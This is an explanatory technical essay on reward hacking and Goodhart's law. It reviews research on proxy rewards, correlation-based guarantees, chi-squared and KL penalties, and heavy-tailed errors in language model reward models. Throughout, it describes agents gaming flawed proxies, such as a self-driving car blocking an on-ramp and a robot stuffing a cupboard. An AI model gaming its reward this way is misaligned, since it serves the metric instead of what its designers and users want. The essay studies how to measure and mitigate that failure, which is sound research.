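If we instead draw the proxy's direction uniformly at random, without mixing in any of the true reward, then in many dimensions almost every proxy is nearly perpendicular to the true reward. The cosine of the angle between two random directions in $d$ dimensions has mean zero and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{d}$, so in 100 dimensions the angle is usually within about 6 degrees of a right angle.

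Optimising a proxy unrelated to the true reward usually changes the true return very little. Suppose an agent visits each of 100 states once and picks one of two actions in each, one with a true reward of 1 and the other with a true reward of 0. A uniformly random policy has an expected true return of 50. An agent that perfectly optimises such a proxy has a 50% chance of making each choice correctly, so its true return also averages 50, and it is between 40 and 60 about 96% of the time. It falls below 50 in 46% of cases. Counting falls of any size therefore makes the proxy look dangerous, even though optimising it doesn't change the true return on average and almost always leaves it far above the worst possible return of 0.

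The commenter who doubted the comparison with language models attributes the paper's falls in true reward to this near-orthogonality, and calls drawing rewards uniformly at random "an extremely dubious assumption". Karwowski and colleagues also cite near-orthogonality, to explain why mixing two random rewards gives a wide range of angles. But it holds for random rewards whose values average to zero, and the values in their rewards do not. Their rewards are never above 0 in ordinary states and never below 0 in end states, so under any two of them the agent tends to do better by finishing quickly.

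The effect on the angle can be large. Two long lists of independent values between −1 and 0 are only about 41 degrees apart. Setting 10% of each list to zero, at positions chosen separately for each, increases the angle to 48 degrees, and setting 90% to zero increases it to 86 degrees. These are the angles before the projection that removes potential shaping, but some of the agreement survives it because the agent's choices affect how soon the run ends. The experiment's proxies therefore share more with the true reward than uniformly random ones would, but nobody selected them to be good stand-ins for it, as a designer would.

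### Proxies built by hand

Karwowski and colleagues contrast their approach with that of Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), who wrote plausible but flawed rewards by hand. Hacking occurred in five of Pan and colleagues' nine settings (56%), almost three times the rate for random mixtures. Pan and colleagues varied the agent's capability by changing its model size, its training time, how finely it could control its actions and how noisy its observations were. More capable agents often achieved a higher proxy reward and a lower true reward than less capable ones.

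This fits the prediction that more optimisation makes a fall in true reward more likely. In some settings, the agent's behaviour changed abruptly and its true reward dropped sharply once the agent passed some level of capability. A steady rise in true reward so far is weak evidence that the rise will continue.

However, the 56% figure is no better as an estimate of the general rate. The researchers built the nine settings to study what goes wrong, so the settings are not a random sample of flawed rewards. Even if they were, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 21% to 86%. The result does show that mistakes a designer might make can easily produce hacking, whereas a random mixture of rewards need not resemble any such mistake.

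A larger and more recent study, *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, 2025), uses yet another unit, the training episode. It analysed 15,247 episodes from five learning algorithms and 15 environments, including Atari games and simulated robots, using an automated detector for six kinds of hacking. When the detector flagged an episode, it was right 78.4% of the time, and it caught 81.7% of the episodes with hacking. For every 100 episodes it flags, we should therefore expect about 96 with hacking in total, including 78 of those flagged. The number flagged is thus close to the true number, provided the detector is equally accurate on new data.

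But an episode can contain an exploit even if true return doesn't fall during training, and true return can fall without the detector recognising anything. In controlled experiments, Shihab found that how often the agent receives a reward, and how well that reward matches the true objective, strongly affected how often it hacked. So even with an accurate detector, the rate of hacking for one set of rewards is a poor guide to the rate for another.

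## What changes when the proxy is known to track the true reward?

People usually keep a proxy because it matched what they wanted on behaviour they had already seen. Laidlaw and colleagues use a traffic simulation in which a few self-driving cars merge onto a highway among human drivers. The true reward depends mainly on how short commutes are, and the proxy depends mainly on the average speed of all the cars. When people drive normally, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. But a self-driving car that optimises the proxy learns to stop on the on-ramp, which keeps the highway traffic moving fast but leaves the cars behind it stuck indefinitely.

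A useful frequency would therefore be how often optimising a proxy does harm, given that the proxy tracks the true reward on familiar behaviour.

To define "tracks", multiply a policy's visit counts by $1-\gamma$ so that they add up to 1. The result, $\mu$, is the share of its discounted time that the policy spends on each state and action. Laidlaw and colleagues take the ordinary correlation between the two rewards over the reference policy's time:

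$$r = \mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[\frac{R_{\text{proxy}}-m_{\text{proxy}}}{\sigma_{\text{proxy}}}\cdot\frac{R_{\text{true}}-m_{\text{true}}}{\sigma_{\text{true}}}\right].$$

Here $m$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of each reward under the reference policy. A reward counts as a proxy if $r > 0$, and hacking means net harm relative to that policy.

The requirement $r > 0$ is weak, since about half of all proxies drawn in a random direction meet it. The value of $r$ matters much more than its sign. The definition also puts no limit on the proxy's errors in states the reference policy never visits.

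### A guarantee from correlation

Correlation does give a guarantee for policies that stay close to the reference policy. Write both rewards in standard units, by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation under the reference policy. Call the results $T$ for the true reward and $P$ for the proxy, and let $e = P - rT$. Under the reference policy, $e$ has mean zero and variance

$$1 - 2r^2 + r^2 = 1 - r^2.$$

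Now switch to another policy $\pi$. Let $G_{\text{true}}$ and $G_{\text{proxy}}$ be its gains over the reference policy in these units. Since $P = rT + e$,

$$G_{\text{proxy}} = r\,G_{\text{true}} + \sum_{s,a} \big(\mu_\pi(s,a) - \mu_{\text{ref}}(s,a)\big)\, e(s,a).$$

The last term is how much the new policy benefits from the proxy's error. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality it is at most $\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}$, where

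$$\chi^2 = \sum_{s,a} \frac{\big(\mu_\pi(s,a)-\mu_{\text{ref}}(s,a)\big)^2}{\mu_{\text{ref}}(s,a)}$$

is the chi-squared divergence between the two policies' visits. Rearranging gives Theorem 5.1 of Laidlaw and colleagues:

$$G_{\text{true}} \;\geq\; \frac{G_{\text{proxy}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}}{r}.$$

A policy that spends all its time on a fraction $p$ of what the reference policy does, in the same proportions, has a divergence of $1/p - 1$. Keeping half of the reference behaviour gives a divergence of 1, and keeping a hundredth gives 99. If the policy does anything that the reference policy never does, the divergence is infinite and there is no guarantee.

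Suppose $r = 0.8$ and the divergence is 1, so the square root is 0.6. A proxy gain of 1 then guarantees a true gain of at least $(1-0.6)/0.8 = 0.5$. A proxy gain of 0.5 guarantees only that the true return falls by no more than 0.125.

The proxy gain cannot exceed $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, again by Cauchy–Schwarz. So the guarantee rules out harm when the policy achieves more than a fraction $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ of this bound. That fraction is 31% for a correlation of 0.95, 60% for 0.8, 87% for 0.5 and 98% for 0.2. With a weak proxy, the theorem therefore rules out harm only for policies that move almost exactly in the proxy's direction.

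This is the same geometry as in Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule, but the angles are measured differently. A correlation weights states and actions by how often the reference policy visits them, instead of equally, so a designer can estimate it from a sample of that policy's behaviour. This weighting also means that the guarantee weakens as the new policy moves away from the reference policy.

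### A rare behaviour that breaks a good proxy

Suppose that at each step a household robot can tidy the room, do nothing, or stuff everything into a cupboard, breaking much of it. The proxy measures how clear the floor looks.

| Behaviour | Share of the reference policy's time | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy | 49.95% | 1 | 1 |
| Stand idle | 49.95% | 0 | 0 |
| Stuff the cupboard | 0.1% | −5 | 2 |

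The correlation between the proxy and the true reward is 0.91, but a robot that maximises the proxy stuffs the cupboard at every step, and its true reward per step falls from 0.49 to −5. Its divergence from the reference policy is 999, so the theorem would rule out harm only if the robot's proxy gain were more than 13.2 standard deviations, and its gain is 3.0.

A robot that always tidies has a divergence of about 1. The theorem guarantees it a true gain of at least 0.63 standard deviations, and its actual gain is 0.96.

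Maximising the right-hand side of the theorem, instead of the proxy alone, gives a robot that tidies about 99.3% of the time and stuffs the cupboard 0.7% of the time. Its true reward per step is 0.96. It still stuffs the cupboard too often because the proxy reward for doing so is too high, but the penalty keeps this rare.

The reference policy has a gain of 0 and a divergence of 0, so a policy that actually maximises the right-hand side can't do worse than the reference policy. It may not do better, though. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for every correlation strictly between 0 and 1 there is an environment in which some policy improves both rewards, but no policy makes the right-hand side positive. They also prove that for every such correlation there is an environment in which maximising the right-hand side yields the best policy under the true reward. These existence results don't show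 which kind of environment is more common. In a talk about the paper, *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, the speaker says that optimising the right-hand side can "kind of provably increase the true reward". The paper guarantees only that the policy will do no harm, unless someone checks that the bound has risen above zero.

The correlation also doesn't determine whether stuffing the cupboard is disastrous or very good. True rewards of about 0.94 for tidying, 0.03 for standing idle and 8.86 for stuffing the cupboard have the same mean, standard deviation and correlation with the proxy as the ones in the table, but under them the robot that stuffs the cupboard does extremely well.

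We can turn this into an average by assuming that the part of the true reward the proxy misses is equally likely to point in any direction, when we weight states and actions by how often the reference policy visits them. The average true gain is then the correlation $r$ times the proxy gain, whatever the divergence. In the earlier case, with a correlation of 0.8, a divergence of 1 and a proxy gain of 0.5, the average true gain is 0.4. With 500 state-action pairs, the spread around that average is about 0.02, so harm would be extraordinarily unlikely even though the theorem doesn't exclude it.

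That assumption is probably too optimistic. A measure of how clear the floor looks misses mess in the cupboard because it only covers the floor, and similar reasons may cause errors across many behaviours at once. But some assumption about the direction of the errors is necessary, because the correlation alone supports only a worst-case conclusion.

### Low error on test data

When a program learns the proxy from human judgements, the people training it usually check its mean squared error on held-out examples of the reference policy's behaviour. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that if this error is at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the variance of the true reward, the correlation is at least $1-\varepsilon$. A learned reward with low error is therefore a well-correlated proxy, so the guarantee and its limits apply to it too.

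In the robot example, the mean squared error is 0.049. If the reference policy stuffed the cupboard only once in 100,000 steps, the error would fall to 0.00049, but the robot that maximises the proxy would be just as destructive. We can get the test error as low as we like, without reducing the harm, by making the overrated behaviour rarer under the reference policy.

How much harm a given test error allows depends on how well the data cover the possible behaviours. Suppose every state and action has a share of at least $m$ in the data. An extension of the argument above shows that optimising the proxy perfectly then costs at most

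$$2\sqrt{\frac{\text{mean squared error}}{m}}$$

of true reward per step, compared with the best policy. For any fixed $m$ above zero, a low enough test error is therefore safe. But "low enough" can be very low. If the data cover 500 combinations evenly, keeping the loss below 0.1 per step requires a mean squared error of 0.000005.

A penalty for leaving the reference policy relaxes this requirement. If the new policy has at least as much proxy return as the reference policy, its true reward per step can be lower by at most

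$$\sqrt{\text{mean squared error} \times \chi^2}.$$

The bound on the loss now depends on how far the policy has moved, rather than on the rarest behaviour in the data. With an error of 0.049 and a divergence of 1, the loss is at most 0.22.

These results show that a learned reward can have a low test error and still lead to a terrible policy, but not that learning will return such a reward. Suppose the designer labels 1,000 steps of the reference policy's behaviour. There is a 37% chance that none of them involves the cupboard, in which case the program has to estimate the cupboard's value by generalising from other examples. If the estimate is 0.5, roughly the average, the optimiser ignores the cupboard and tidies, because harm requires an estimate above 1.

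The program may be unlikely to overrate a single unseen bad behaviour enough for the optimiser to choose it. But if the robot could do 1,000 unseen bad things, and the program had an independent 1% chance of overrating each one that much, it would almost certainly overrate at least one. A claim about what learning typically produces therefore needs assumptions about how the program generalises and how many unfamiliar behaviours the optimiser can reach.

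The penalty has the same problem, because its strength depends on $r$. If the 1,000 labelled steps contain no cupboard, the proxy matches the true reward on all of them. The measured correlation is then exactly 1, so the recommended penalty is zero and nothing keeps the robot away from the cupboard.

### Experiments with five correlated proxies

Laidlaw and colleagues tested their definition and their penalty in five environments. One is the traffic simulation. In the second, a policy sets lockdown rules in a simulated pandemic, and the proxy omits the political damage they cause. In the third, a policy gives insulin to a simulated patient with diabetes, and the proxy favours cheap treatment over health. In the fourth, a robot waters tomatoes in a small grid world, but the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appear to be watered. In the fifth, a language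 model answers prompts, with a 70-million-parameter reward model as the proxy and an 8-billion-parameter reward model serving as the true reward.

In all five, the proxy correlated with the true reward under a sensible reference policy, and optimising it without a penalty produced a policy with lower true return than the reference. The table gives the median true return over five runs. The KL penalty, the usual one for language models, is based on the KL divergence between the two policies' choices of action. KL divergence measures, in nats, how far one probability distribution has moved from another. The last penalty uses the chi-squared divergence between the two policies' visits, as in the theorem.

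| Environment | Reference policy | Proxy, no penalty | Proxy, KL penalty on actions | Proxy, chi-squared penalty on visits | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
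| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | — |

The chi-squared penalty prevented net harm in every task. It achieved about 86% of the improvement from training on the true reward in the insulin task, but about 11% in the pandemic task.

Penalising actions can fail because small changes in action add up. Suppose a policy starts in a good state and has a 1% chance of leaving it for good at each step. Doubling that chance to 2% adds only about 0.004 nats of divergence per step in the good state, but with $\gamma = 0.99$ it reduces the discounted time there by a third. Similarly, a policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step can end with glucose levels far outside the healthy range.

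Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for any correlation between 0 and 1 and a very broad class of penalties on actions, there is an environment with a policy that raises the penalised proxy and lowers the true return. This is another existence result, and it doesn't show that the harmful policy has the highest penalised return or that training would reach it. There is also no distinction between actions and visits for a language model that gives one answer to one prompt, because the whole answer is a single action.

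The chi-squared divergence also grows much faster than the KL divergence when a policy favours behaviour that is rare under the reference policy. For the robot that always stuffs the cupboard, the KL divergence from the reference policy is about 6.9 nats, while the chi-squared divergence is 999. Whether a KL penalty is enough depends on how large the proxy's rare errors can be, which is the subject of the next section.

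Five failures out of five don't mean that correlated proxies usually fail. Pan and colleagues had already used the traffic, pandemic and insulin tasks as examples of reward hacking. Laidlaw and colleagues also tuned the training settings so that hacking would occur when no penalty was applied. That makes sense for testing a remedy, but it means the result doesn't show how often hacking occurs.

For each kind of penalty, the table also reports the strength that gave the best true return. A designer who can't measure the true return would have to choose the strength some other way. The results show that a suitable strength existed in each environment, but they don't show that a designer would have found it.

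### Optimising for the worst correlated reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, make the worst case the objective. They consider every true reward with a given mean, standard deviation and correlation with the proxy, and look for the policy whose lowest return over this whole set is highest. For a policy that does nothing the reference policy never does, they derive the worst case in closed form:

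$$G_{\text{true}} \;\geq\; r\,G_{\text{proxy}} - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - G_{\text{proxy}}^2}.$$

With a correlation of 0.8 and a divergence of 1, a proxy gain of 1 guarantees a true gain of 0.8 instead of 0.5, and a proxy gain of 0.5 allows a loss of up to 0.12 instead of 0.125. The two bounds turn positive at the same point, so the sharper one doesn't show that any more policies are harmless, but it does improve the estimate of how much they gain or lose.

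Liu and colleagues trained policies on this objective in the same five environments and compared them with policies trained using the earlier chi-squared penalty. The table gives the true return each policy achieved and its worst-case return, on a scale where the reference policy scores 0. The worst-case figures exclude runs that reached states and actions the reference policy never visits, since the true reward there could be arbitrarily bad.

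| Environment | Earlier penalty, true | Earlier penalty, worst case | Robust method, true | Robust method, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 16.9 | −19,600 | 12.7 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −1.0 | −5,310,000 | 1.3 | −63 |
| Insulin | 6,000 | −27.5 | 6,300 | −1.7 |
| Tomatoes | 6.3 | −1.5 | 4.6 | −1.4 |
| Language model | 8.3 | −1.8 | 5.4 | −0.1 |

The robust method greatly improved most worst-case scores, but none reached 0. The untrained reference policy scores 0 under every reward in the set, so each robust policy did worse on its own objective than no training would have. The guarantee applies to the exact solution of the optimisation problem, which training a neural network with estimated divergences did not find. The convergence proof shows only that training approaches a point where, up to estimation error, small changes to the policy no longer help much.

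The actual true returns were much better. Nine of the ten policies in the table beat the reference policy, although each would have done worse under some correlated true reward. At least for these penalised policies, the existence of a bad correlated reward was a poor predictor of performance under the actual one.

Liu and colleagues came close to measuring an average in a further experiment. They assumed the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as commute time and acceleration in the traffic task. They drew 1,000 sets of weights at each of several correlation levels and calculated how well the trained policies did under each set. In both tasks they tried, traffic and the pandemic, the reference policy had the lowest average return at every level, so optimising the proxy with a penalty helped on average over these rewards. This average depends on how the researchers drew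 the weights, and it covers only policies trained with some protection against hacking.

Knowing the features also makes a worst-case guarantee easier to achieve. Liu and colleagues trained a version of their method that considers only weighted sums of the proxy's features. Its worst case over such rewards was 0.20 in traffic and 0.65 in the pandemic, both better than the reference policy. When the rewards could instead use the features of the true reward, including the political cost that the pandemic proxy omits, the worst cases fell to −0.12 and −0.17, so the guarantee covered errors in the weights but not a missing feature.

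### Repairing the proxy

Penalties keep the policy where the proxy is known to work. The alternative is to let the policy leave that region and collect new information about where it goes. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* describes a method that first trains a policy on a hand-written proxy. A person then compares runs of that policy with runs of the reference policy, and the method uses these comparisons to learn a correction to add to the proxy. It repeats these steps with the corrected reward.

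When the person disagrees with the proxy about which of two runs is better, the correction could raise the reward of the run the person prefers or lower the reward of the other. The method favours lowering, on the assumption that most hacks exploit behaviour the proxy overrates. In the cupboard example, the robot would fill the cupboard in the first round, the person would prefer the reference policy's behaviour, and the method would lower the reward for filling the cupboard. This wouldn't require the designer to have thought of the cupboard beforehand.

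The paper proves that if the policy stays the same from one round to the next, its true return is at least that of the reference policy. Roughly, if the person had preferred the reference policy's runs, the corrected reward would have to match that preference, and the policy would no longer be the best one under that reward. This is a worst-case guarantee, since it holds for every true reward that meets the assumptions, but it doesn't show that the policy will ever stop changing. The proof assumes that the person makes no mistakes, compares every relevant pair of runs, and judges each run by how far its decisions fall short of the best available ones.

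A second guarantee applies to a variant that explores when it is uncertain. If the return of a run is a weighted sum of known features, the total shortfall from the best policy over $T$ rounds grows only in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, so the average shortfall per round tends to zero. This average is over rounds of training, not over the proxies that designers might write. The guarantee also holds for every true reward in the class, with high probability over the randomness in the data.

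The researchers tested the version without deliberate exploration, so the second guarantee doesn't apply to their experiments. They also simulated the person's choices as noisy and based on true return, which doesn't meet the first guarantee's assumptions. Even so, the repaired rewards produced policies that beat the reference policy in all four environments (traffic, the pandemic, insulin and tomatoes). The results are averages over three runs. The method did at least as well as penalising divergence from the reference policy, and it still worked when the reference policy was a randomly initialised network.

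The researchers also optimised the repaired rewards for longer than they had during the repair. In the traffic and pandemic tasks, true performance stayed the same or improved. In the insulin task, it eventually got worse, so the repaired reward was safe only up to a certain level of optimisation.

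## How do rare large errors in the proxy affect strong optimisation?

The cupboard example had a single overrated behaviour. Most proxies make errors of many sizes, and a simple statistical model shows what strong optimisation does with them. Suppose a language model can give many different answers to a prompt. Each answer has a true value $V$, and the proxy gives it the score

$$U = V + X,$$

where $X$ is the error. If we draw answers at random from the reference policy, $V$ and $X$ are random as well. Optimisation favours answers with high scores, so we want to know how good those answers are on average. To begin with, assume that $V$ and $X$ are independent, so the proxy makes the same kinds of error on good answers as on bad ones.

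### Where a high score comes from

Let the true value $V$ and the error $X$ be independent and standard normal. The expected true value is then half the proxy score, so a higher score still means a better answer on average. For example, an answer with a score of 6 has an expected true value of 3. The probability density of a true value $v$ together with an error $x$ is proportional to $e^{-(v^2+x^2)/2}$, so a score of 6 is about 8,100 times as likely to come from a true value of 3 and an error of 3 as from a true value of 0 and an error of 6.

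Now replace the normal error with one that has the density

$$f(x) = \frac{2}{\pi(1+x^2)^2}.$$

This error also has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the correlation between proxy and true value is still 0.71. But its density falls only as $1/x^4$ for large $x$, so it is heavy-tailed. A proxy score of 6 is now 6.6 times as likely to come from a true value of 0 and an error of 6 as from a true value of 3 and an error of 3.

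| Proxy score | Expected true value, normal error | Expected true value, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.24 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.51 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.34 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.42 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 0.20 |

With the heavy-tailed error, the expected true value peaks at about 1.5 and then falls back towards 0, the average for an answer drawn at random. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that, for a wide class of distributions, the average true value of answers that score at least $t$ tends to the ordinary average of $V$ as $t$ grows. They assume that $V$ and $X$ are independent, that $V$ has a finite mean, and that $X$ is subexponential, which is slightly stronger than heavy-tailed. The tail of $V$ must also be lighter than the tail of $X$ by a factor that grows faster than the score.

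The designer loses almost all of a possible gain of 1.5 but does no worse than the reference policy, which already gave zero. There is no net harm because the error is independent of the answer's quality. A good answer needs a smaller error than a bad one to reach a given high score, and smaller errors are more common, so high-scoring answers are still slightly better than average.

### Useless and harmful optimisation

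*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak law, under which over-optimising the proxy is useless, from a strong law, under which it is harmful. The paper examines the correlation between score and true value among only the highest-scoring answers. A correlation near zero corresponds to the weak law, and a negative correlation to the strong law.

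Exponential errors give the weak law. Suppose true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and errors are exponential with a mean of 0.1. For a threshold $m$ above 1, an answer with true value $v$ passes with probability $e^{-10(m-v)}$. Raising the threshold by 0.1 divides this probability by $e$ for every answer, so the mix of answers that pass stays the same. Their average true value reaches 0.90 once the designer selects the top 10%, and further selection does not change it.

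For the strong law, El-Mhamdi and Hoang keep the evenly spread true values but use errors whose density falls as a power, $x^{-\beta}$ with $\beta > 3$. At high thresholds, answers with true value $v$ that pass have an average score of

$$m + \frac{m-v}{\beta-2}.$$

With $\beta = 5$ and a threshold of 10, the average proxy score among selected answers is 13.3 for the worst answers and 13.0 for the best. Bad answers need a larger error to pass the threshold, and under a power law, the larger the required error, the more the actual error tends to exceed it. Among the selected answers, a higher score therefore indicates a lower true value. As the threshold rises, the average true value first increases and then falls back to 0.5, its level without optimisation. "Harmful" here therefore means that strong selection does worse than milder selection, though still no worse than the reference policy.

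If the true value also follows a power law, the outcome depends on which tail is heavier. When the true value has the heavier tail, an extreme score usually comes from an extremely good answer, and the correlation between proxy and true value among the top answers tends to 1. When the error has the heavier tail, the correlation turns negative, though this may require very strong selection. In one case that El-Mhamdi and Hoang calculate, with errors 256 times smaller than the typical spread of true values, the correlation turns negative only among around the top one in four million answers.

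The correlation among top answers can mislead, however. In the normal example it also tends to zero, although the true value keeps rising by half a point for every point of score. The average true value is a better guide, and Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, work out its limit when the true value is bounded and the error is independent of it. What matters is how steeply the logarithm of the error's density falls at large errors:

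- If it falls ever more steeply, as for normal errors, the average true value tends to the highest possible.
- If the slope settles at a constant, as for exponential errors, it tends to a plateau between the average and the maximum.
- If it flattens out, as for power laws, the true value returns to its average.

These results describe limits, and practical selection may stop far short of them. Gui and colleagues simulated picking the highest-scoring of up to 512 answers, with errors drawn from Student's t-distribution. This distribution is always heavy-tailed, but its tail gets lighter as its degrees-of-freedom parameter rises. With 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom, the true value had started to fall by the time there were 512 answers. With 30, it was still rising at that point.

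### Errors that depend on the true value

In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop the independence assumption and redefine the terms by what happens to the true value. Goodhart's law is benign if the correlation among top answers vanishes but the true value still goes to its maximum, weak if the true value stays below its maximum, and strong if it goes to its minimum. Under these definitions, the return to the average, which El-Mhamdi and Hoang count as strong, is only weak.

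If $V$ and $X$ are jointly normal with mean zero, variances $a$ and $b$ and covariance $c$, then

$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid U = u] = \frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\,u.$$

The numerator is the covariance between the true value and the proxy. So if the two are positively correlated before selection, selecting for higher proxy scores raises the true value without limit, however the error depends on the true value. Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that the true value varies more than the error, which guarantees a positive correlation.

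Their other example is much worse. The true value $V$ is exponential with mean 1. Given $V = v$, the chance that the error exceeds $x$ is

$$P(X > x \mid V = v) = e^{-v\,(x^{\,b-1}-1)} \quad \text{for } x \geq 1,$$

where $b$ is now a number that sets the weight of the tail. (The paper also includes a scale factor, set to 1 here.) Averaged over all answers, this chance is $x^{-(b-1)}$, an ordinary power law. But nearly all of the large errors occur on answers with almost no true value. With $b = 4$, an error above 100 is plausible only if $v$ is around one millionth.

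Majka and El-Mhamdi prove that, for high thresholds $m$, the average true value of the answers that pass is about $m^{-(b-1)}$. With $b = 4$ and a threshold of 100, this is one millionth, compared with 1 for an answer drawn at random. Strong optimisation does net harm this time, because the true value falls to its minimum instead of its average. Yet the proxy seems good before strong optimisation. Its correlation with the true value is 0.65, and at a threshold of 5 the answers that pass have an average true value of about 3.5.

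In this example, a heavier tail also leads to a higher average true value, the opposite of its effect before. Large errors are more common with $b = 3$ than with $b = 4$, but the average true value at a threshold of 100 is one ten-thousandth, a hundred times higher than with $b = 4$. With the lighter tail, an answer must be even worse to receive a large error. Predicting the outcome therefore requires knowing which answers receive large errors as well as how common those errors are.

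The true value in this example cannot fall below 0, which limits the harm. In another existence result, El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case with no lower bound. The error has mean zero and the same variance at every true value, but its tail is slightly heavier for worse answers. As selection becomes stronger, the average true value falls without limit.

Majka and El-Mhamdi's abstract states that dependence doesn't change the nature of the effect when both tails are light. They show this only for jointly normal variables, and it is not true in general. Suppose half of all answers are correct, and proxy scores are normal, with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 for correct answers and mean −1 and standard deviation 2 for wrong ones. Among answers with a score of 2, 79% are correct. The share falls to 34% at a score of 4 and 0.3% at 6, far below the 50% expected from picking at random. Gui and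 colleagues prove more generally that when the true value is bounded and the errors are normal with a spread that depends on it, extreme selection leads to whichever true value has the largest spread of errors.

In Kwa and colleagues' own example, the true value is standard normal and the proxy makes normal errors, averaging zero, only on answers with true values between −1 and 1. They say that the true value approaches 0 under strong selection. The limit should be 1, because within that range better answers still need smaller errors to reach the same proxy score. But they are right that the true value doesn't grow without bound, whereas it would with independent normal errors.

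El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommender system whose user gradually comes to like whatever the system has shown them. The proxy underestimated how strongly this happens. Across 100,000 versions of the system, the proxy had a correlation of 0.8 with the true score. The highest true score was 56,539, but the version with the highest proxy score, 61,099, had a true score of only 986. They caution that such a simple example is not compelling evidence about what happens in practice.

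### High proxy reward at little KL divergence

So far the optimiser has simply selected answers by their scores. With the usual KL penalty, training instead maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[U] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $\beta$ sets the price of moving away from the reference policy. Kwa and colleagues show that a policy can stay very close to the reference policy and still exploit the proxy's errors.

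They prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, then for any target, however high, and any KL divergence above zero, however small, some policy exceeds the target and stays within the divergence. The policy mostly behaves as before, but it gives answers with enormous scores slightly more often. Suppose a score above $t$ has probability $t^{-3}$ under the reference policy, for $t \geq 1$:

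| Scores made more likely | Reference probability | New probability | Gain in average proxy reward | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1,000 | $10^{-9}$ | 1% | 15 | 0.15 |
| Above 100,000 | $10^{-15}$ | 0.01% | 15 | 0.0024 |

Both policies gain the same amount of proxy reward, but the one that relies on rarer answers has a KL divergence about 60 times smaller. If scores were normally distributed, a divergence of 0.0024 nats could raise the average score by at most 0.07 standard deviations.

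The true value barely changes. If it is light-tailed under the reference policy, its average approaches the reference average as the divergence goes to zero. Kwa and colleagues call this lack of improvement "catastrophic Goodhart", but the small divergence also limits how much true value is lost. If the answers with enormous proxy scores are worthless, a policy that gives them 0.01% of the time loses about 0.01% of its value.

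The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that they are optimal. No policy is optimal in this setting, because the penalised objective has no upper bound. A policy could also combine the rare answers with a real improvement in its ordinary ones. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that the low-divergence policies are only one family of high-performing policies, and that the outcome depends on how training proceeds. They think it more likely that the proxy reward and the divergence both grow, in which case the true value could also rise.

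They have a stronger argument for a modified objective, in which the designer passes the average proxy reward through a function with an upper limit and then subtracts the KL divergence. Under this objective, every near-optimal policy has a divergence close to zero, and therefore about the same true value as the reference policy. For the common practice of holding the divergence at a fixed target, they claim only that a lack of improvement is likely, and support this with an informal model.

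The theorem for light tails is about the optimal policy itself. If the true value and the error are independent and light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit, then the optimal policy's true value grows without limit as the penalty weight $\beta$ goes to zero. When the true value and the error are both standard normal, the optimal policy's true value is exactly $1/\beta$, so halving $\beta$ doubles it.

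The designer can also change the penalty. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, replace the KL divergence with Rényi divergences, which give more weight to large increases in probability. The Rényi divergence of order 2 is $\log(1+\chi^2)$, where $\chi^2$ is the chi-squared divergence that Laidlaw and colleagues used. In the table, moving to the rarer answers shrinks the KL divergence but raises $\chi^2$ from about 100,000 to 10 million. Zhang and colleagues prove that, when the reward's tail is heavy but lighter than any power law, bounding the Rényi divergence also bounds the policy's proxy reward. This prevents enormous proxy gains at a small divergence, but it doesn't ensure that the remaining gains are real.

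### Are the errors of real reward models heavy-tailed?

Strictly speaking, no real language model meets the theorem's condition, because a limited context length allows only finitely many answers, so the scores have a maximum. Kwa and colleagues therefore ask whether scores look heavy-tailed over the range that matters.

The researchers examined two reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling 7B-alpha, with 7 billion. Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by a chat model looked roughly normal. So did the smaller model's scores for random strings of tokens, but it was unclear whether Starling's scores for such strings were normal too. The researchers also searched for the token string that Starling would score highest. The best one they found scored 2.24, against an average of −0.33, and the chat model was extraordinarily unlikely to write it. A policy that produced it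 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the chat model and gain only 0.026 in average proxy reward. The theorem assumes that a policy can reach enormous scores with little KL divergence, and these reward models showed no sign of that.

A sample of 16,000 texts can miss rare errors, though. Suppose the true value and the error are both standard normal, except that one text in 100,000 gets an error with a standard deviation of 10. There is an 85% chance that the sample contains no such text. Yet the expected true value falls from 3.0 at a score of 6 to 0.47 at 8 and 0.10 at 10. This error is light-tailed, because its tails are eventually normal, but it acts like a heavy-tailed one over the range in which a designer would select. The search for high-scoring strings partly addresses this problem, but it explored only a tiny part of the possible strings.

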